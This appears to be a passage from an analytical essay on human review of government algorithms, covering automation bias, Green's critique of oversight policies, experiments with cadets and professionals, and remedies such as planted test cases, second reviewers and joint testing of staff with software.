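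People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow its advice. The estimated chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 19% for those least familiar with AI, rose to 29% with some familiarity, and fell to 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

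Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. A better measure of the quality of people's trust is the share of changes affecting accuracy that were corrections. Among participants who had done badly in practice, this share was about 50% for those with little background in AI, so they spoiled about as many answers as they fixed. It was nearly 70% for those with the most background. The survey took place in 2022, however, and familiarity with AI probably means something different now that so many people use chatbots.

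In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) examined whether soldiers behave differently by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and civilians in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and practice scores.

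The cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when they had read that it had been extensively tested as when they had read that it was still in testing. This made little difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

The experiment can't show whether West Point's training, which includes courses on AI, explains the cadets' results. The cadets took the test three years after the comparison group, had chosen a military career, and were already much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52%. They were also students rather than experienced officers under fire.

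Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make needless distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust, because it seems to include rounds where the participant had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

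### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Reviewers may also follow the same software's advice more readily for some people than for others. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this selective adherence. In their experiment in the Netherlands, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person's group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference, so the problem isn't limited to software.

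Civil servants in a later version of the experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, which had recently come to light, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If that is right, the pattern might return as memories of the scandal fade, but a single experiment can't establish this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also found no sign that people trusted algorithms more than experts, which is some evidence against a general bias towards machines.

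Selective adherence can create unfairness even if the software is fair. For example, the software might wrongly refuse 50 claimants in each of two groups of 1,000. If reviewers catch 70% of these refusals in the first group and 40% in the second, 15 people in the first group and 30 in the second go without money they are owed. The average catch rate of 55% would not show this difference.

### Reviewers who have nothing to check against

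In the hardest rounds of the aircraft test, one of the identifying features was completely hidden, so participants couldn't verify the advice however carefully they looked. A caseworker who sees only a risk score is in a similar position, because she has no way to tell whether the score is right.

If a reviewer overturns 5% of outputs at random, she raises an error rate of 5% to 9.5%. She would do less damage by approving everything. Yet regulators in Europe and Britain have warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. To avoid this, an agency could push its staff to disagree more, but that reduces errors only if they have some way of telling which outputs are wrong.

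### Losing the skill to disagree

Reviewers may also get worse at spotting errors once software handles the ordinary claims they used to learn from. Bainbridge described this danger in industrial plants, and it is plausible in offices too, but the studies of courts and child-protection agencies didn't follow reviewers long enough to measure it.

An agency could measure skill loss fairly cheaply by having each caseworker decide 50 old claims a year without the software. The pooled results would show whether staff were getting worse and whether newcomers ever became as good as the people they replaced. The exercise would also give caseworkers some of the practice they had lost.

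### When it is easier to agree

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend the next step in an immigration case, which may be enforcement action against an adult or a child. A decision notice from the ICO, Britain's information regulator, quotes a Home Office description of the tool's "business rules", which include or exclude cases based on set conditions. According to Eastern Eye, the government says an official reviews every recommendation, but critics fear caseworkers will simply rubber-stamp them.

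*The Guardian* reported that officials must explain in writing why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. If the explanation brought the time for a rejection to five minutes, an official with an average of 144 seconds per case would use up the time for about two cases whenever she disagreed. She would probably still reject a recommendation that was plainly wrong, but she would have a reason to accept one she merely doubted.

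Making overrides harder may prevent careless decisions. Allegheny County, for example, requires a supervisor to approve some overrides. In the formula, the extra effort lowers *o* as well as *k*. A similar rule might even have helped the mid-Atlantic court, where most judges' overrides made the results worse. Whether it would help in immigration depends on how often officials' objections are right, and no public figures appear to show this for IPIC.

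### Green's case against oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and other documents on the subject. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, 14 emphasise officials' discretion, and seven call for oversight that is "meaningful". He argues that people usually can't do what these three approaches require.

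An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does almost nothing. Letting reviewers override the algorithm doesn't guarantee better results either, because people are poor at telling which outputs to override. In London, for instance, police officers judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Documents that call for meaningful oversight generally state that reviewers should understand the algorithm and avoid relying on it too much. But explanations of the algorithm's output can make people trust wrong recommendations more, and automation bias persists even when people are told to verify the output.

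Green also gives a general reason for pessimism about human review. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. He thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one. This is often true of a risk score, but less so of a factual claim. A caseworker might need an hour to find the one relevant test result in a file, but only seconds to confirm it once the software has pointed to the page.

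Green's second criticism is that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

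He also describes how Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. But the chief had also acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Even if an officer rejected 90% of its wrong matches and kept every right one, she would pass on nearly ten wrong matches for every four right ones. The leaders who bought the system are more responsible for its errors than the officer is, though she may take the blame as what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

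Green therefore wants agencies to show in writing that an algorithm is suitable before they use it for important decisions. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could mostly decide matters that follow fixed rules, while people alone would decide where the need for discretion was high and the algorithm was untrustworthy. In between, people would make the decision unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved it.

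The agency would also have to show that its reviewers could do the checking expected of them. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green's model is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argued that people should monitor AI only where there is proof that human monitoring prevents harm in that particular use.

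### Reviewers who do catch errors

Some reviewers succeed, an obvious objection to Green's argument. Green acknowledges their success, citing the Allegheny County workers who overrode many faulty scores, and the later Colorado trial also suggests that review can work.

These results show that people can sometimes provide useful oversight, but not that an agency can assume they will. In both places the staff had information beyond the score, and a reviewer with only the score might do far worse. Green's demand for evidence is therefore still justified, and arguably more so because results vary so much from one office to another.

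His default of keeping decisions entirely human while an agency gathers evidence is more debatable, because it is safe only if the human decisions are good. If unaided caseworkers get 15% of claims wrong and a reviewed tool would get 6% wrong, delaying the tool for a year in an office that handles 10,000 claims a year gives 900 more people the wrong result. Instead of waiting for perfect evidence, an agency could run a short randomised trial on part of its caseload. It should also have to publish how accurate the old process was, so that people can tell whether keeping it is the cautious choice.

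### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

One of the larger direct tests of oversight comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some received recommendations from a system designed to be fair, and others from a generic system that discriminated.

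Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. This alone would be weak evidence that oversight fails, because a discriminatory system may give the same advice as a fair one in most cases, so even an excellent reviewer might follow both about equally often. But the researchers also examined people's decisions and found that human oversight did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The EU Policy Lab (2025) adds that oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

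Replacing the system with fair AI reduced gender bias in the decisions, but not bias by nationality. This supports Green's view that an agency should repair a biased tool rather than count on its staff to correct it. The participants were making decisions in an experiment and weren't government officials, but unlike the participants in most studies of oversight, they worked in the fields being tested.

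### Deciding before seeing the output

One remedy is to have reviewers reach their own answer before seeing the software's, so that they have to think about the case before it can influence them. Green cites experiments in which making a preliminary decision improved people's use of an algorithm, and considers the method promising.

In both aircraft experiments, people answered before seeing the advice, and wrong advice still led some to change right answers. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice straight away, so they can't show how much answering first helped. Answering first might also make people more stubborn, even when the advice is right.

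The method uses up the time the software was meant to save, because the reviewer does the whole job herself before looking at the software's work. An agency with 200 claims per shift could apply it to a random 20 of them. That would preserve most of the time saved and, as in Dane County's trial, would show how much the software influences her decisions on the rest.

### Making both answers equally hard

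No experiment appears to have measured what happens when accepting a recommendation takes as much work as rejecting it. The best indirect evidence, which De-Arteaga and colleagues mention, is a finding that people show less automation bias when they expect to answer to others for their decisions. Requiring Home Office caseworkers to give a reason for accepting a recommendation to remove someone would at least make them look for a reason.

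If each written reason takes 20 seconds, a caseworker with 200 cases would spend 67 minutes of her shift writing them. Tired staff would soon paste the same sentence into every form. It may be better to ask for reasons less often and have somebody read them. For example, a supervisor could choose five decisions a day at random, including acceptances, and ask the caseworker to explain what she checked.

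### Planting cases with known answers

Airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into some X-ray images to see whether screeners notice them. A benefits agency could test its reviewers in a similar way by giving them claims it has already settled, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation. It would have to remove the test claims before anyone sent a letter or a payment. It should also include settled claims with correct recommendations, since a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would catch every planted error.

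Test cases measure *k* and *o* directly, which almost nothing else does in an office where it may take years to learn the truth about a live claim. But measuring each reviewer takes time. With two planted errors per shift, an agency would have 40 results for each reviewer after 20 shifts. If a reviewer caught 40% of them, her true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 55%. That is enough to tell her apart from someone who catches 70%, but not from someone who catches 50%. Pooling results across the whole office would give a useful answer much sooner.

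Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but there seems to be no public study of this effect on officials who review AI recommendations.

### Adding a second reviewer

Whether a second reviewer improves decisions depends on who can overturn the machine. The table gives the final error rate when the software gets 5% of cases wrong and the two reviewers make their mistakes independently.

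| Reviewers | One reviewer | Two, either can overturn | Two, both must agree to overturn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each catches 40% and overturns 3% of correct outputs | 5.85% | 7.41% | 4.29% |
| Each catches 70% and overturns 1% of correct outputs | 2.45% | 2.34% | 2.56% |

If both reviewers are weak, letting either one overturn the software increases errors, because their false objections add up. Requiring both to agree removes most of those objections and brings the error rate below that of the software alone. With two good reviewers, neither rule makes much difference, although the second person doubles the cost.

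Two reviewers seldom err independently. If both read the same misleading summary, they will tend to miss the same mistakes, and the second may relax because the first has already looked. The second reviewer is more useful if she works separately and has another source, such as a phone call to the claimant's doctor. The EU requires separate review for biometric matches, which two people must confirm. The available evidence doesn't measure how much a second reviewer improves government decisions made with current software.

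### Training and feedback

Green reviews research suggesting that training reduces some aspects of automation bias but doesn't remove it. The cadets' results are encouraging, but training may not explain them, because cadets differ from other people in other ways too. Horowitz and Kahn's curve raises the possibility that a short introduction to AI could backfire by making people familiar enough with AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits. However, their data compare different people and don't follow anyone through a course.

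Practice on settled cases looks more promising than a lecture, although the benefit of feedback was uncertain in the studies that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Reviewers need to know when their particular software tends to be wrong, and practice would also teach them that. They would need to learn it again after an update.

### Testing the people and the software together

An accurate algorithm and a competent official can still make bad decisions together, so an agency needs to test the combination. Green proposes testing it first with members of the public in a laboratory, because such experiments are quick and expose obvious design problems. Practitioners would then try the improved version before anyone used it on real cases. When he surveyed the field, no policy required such a test before deployment.

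The test should match normal working conditions as closely as possible. If caseworkers will have 144 seconds per claim, giving them ten minutes in the experiment will make review look more effective than it is. If only one claim in 20 will have a wrong recommendation, a test in which half the recommendations are wrong may keep caseworkers unusually suspicious. The agency should then report *m*, *k* and *o* separately, for each type of claim and each group of claimants, as well as the final error rate.

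The agency can use those numbers to decide what to change. A low catch rate with few false objections suggests that reviewers lack time or information, or trust the outputs too much. The agency can try giving them fewer cases and access to the original records. If reviewers catch many errors but also overturn many correct outputs, requiring a colleague to confirm each override may help. If they overturn right and wrong outputs at about the same rate, they add little except delay and new mistakes, so the agency has to give them something to check the outputs against or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

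Green also wants monitoring to continue after a tool goes into use, because officials' responses to it can change. Judges in some courts have changed how they use risk scores over time. A test from the first month is therefore weak evidence of how officials will use the tool in the third year. By then, the software may have had several updates, and half the reviewers may never have decided a claim without it.
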